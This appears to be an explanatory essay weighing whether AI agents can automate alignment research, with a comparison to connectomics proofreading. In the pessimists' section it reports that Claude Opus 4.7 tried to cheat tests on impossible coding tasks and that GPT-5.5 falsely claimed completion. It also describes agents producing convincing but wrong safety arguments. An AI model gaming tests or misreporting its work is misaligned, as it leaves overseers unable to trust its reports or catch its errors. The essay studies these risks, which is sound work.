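Many alignment problems are engineering problems with measurable results, and the agents already work on these quickly and cheaply. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding computing chips, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

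Alignment experiments also don't need tissue, microscopes or animals. Shiu and colleagues needed a suitable strain of fly for every type of neuron they tested. An alignment agent can train a small model in half an hour, see the result and try again. This removes one of the limits that kept neuroscience slow even after tracing took less work. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas may make up for poor judgement about which ones are promising.

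Checking a result is also often easier than producing it. Finding a good method took about 150 attempts per fault, but testing it on a hidden benchmark takes a single run. If this holds more generally, people could supervise far more research than they could do themselves. Anthropic expects evaluation to replace new ideas as the main bottleneck, much as proofreading replaced tracing in connectomics.

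The most direct evidence for the plan is a test in which a model helped align a slightly more capable one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's score on Petri to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Published training recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands of examples or more.

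That is impressive, but the agent was working to raise the same Petri score, so the 65 percent is its best result from many tries on a familiar test. The two models were also very close, at 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, and the plan will sometimes have to work across larger differences in capability.

### The pessimists' case

Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents can do crisp tasks. They worry about conceptual work that only looks right, such as an argument that we can learn about a much larger model from an experiment on a small one. People reward such arguments for being convincing. If people can't tell convincing arguments from correct ones, training on their approval will produce errors that they tend to miss.

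Science has often recovered from this kind of error. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory showed that they were wrong. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because a wrong safety assessment might come to light only when a dangerous model is released. AI agents could also write more than researchers have time to read carefully.

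Some of the errors would be unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model under study. Less visible clues could also reveal it, and a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for them.

Their evidence from existing models comes mostly from tasks where people can still see what went wrong. When researchers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29 percent of cases. This shows that models will claim success they haven't had, but nobody has measured how often they make undetected errors in conceptual work, which is by nature hard to measure.

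Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to train agents on tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't. The other is to split a hard judgement into easier ones that people can check separately. Splitting works well for a logical argument, where the pieces fit together by fixed rules. But a safety assessment has to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that share assumptions, and existing methods don't provide a way to do that.

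The disagreement is mostly about the first remedy. Anthropic hopes that agents will find better ways for weak supervisors to train strong models, and that developers can use these to train agents on vaguer tasks. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm that a skill has carried over to a task they can't judge. The agents' best method showed no clear benefit on a production model, so Anthropic's hope is still untested. The agents' success on ten faults doesn't refute the pessimists, because those faults were chosen for being measurable. Chen and colleagues themselves say that their results may not extend to open-ended research.

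### Which parts resemble proofreading

| Alignment task | What can settle a dispute | Like proofreading? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a fault that benchmarks measure | A hidden benchmark | Yes |
| Repeating an experiment or finding a bug in its code | Running it again | Yes |
| Labelling a network's neurons | The neurons' activity on new text | Mostly |
| Explaining why a model misbehaved | Changing the suspected cause and running the model again | Partly |
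| Designing a test for a new kind of fault | Experts' opinions on whether it measures the right thing | Little |
| Deciding whether a more capable model is safe | Nothing conclusive before release | No |

For the tasks at the top of the table, connectomics suggests that AI could save a lot of labour, with people checking the work instead of doing it. Agents may achieve this sooner than proofreading software did, because they can design and run their own experiments. But the whole field won't speed up as much if the tasks at the bottom stay slow, and agents could make those tasks take longer by producing more evidence for people to weigh.

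Researchers can try to move tasks up the table. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, so that the right conclusions are known but the agents haven't seen them. They also suggest using tasks that an expert can judge and a novice can't, to learn which methods help the novice judge correctly. Both would give conceptual work something like connectomics' proofread neurons, which are known answers to check against, though only for questions that people have already answered.

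Chen and colleagues suggest training a program to predict which new faults the next generation of models will have from the faults of earlier generations. Such a program would have few examples to learn from. Autoproof had 40,000 past decisions, while a company that had released 30 models would have 29 steps from one generation to the next.
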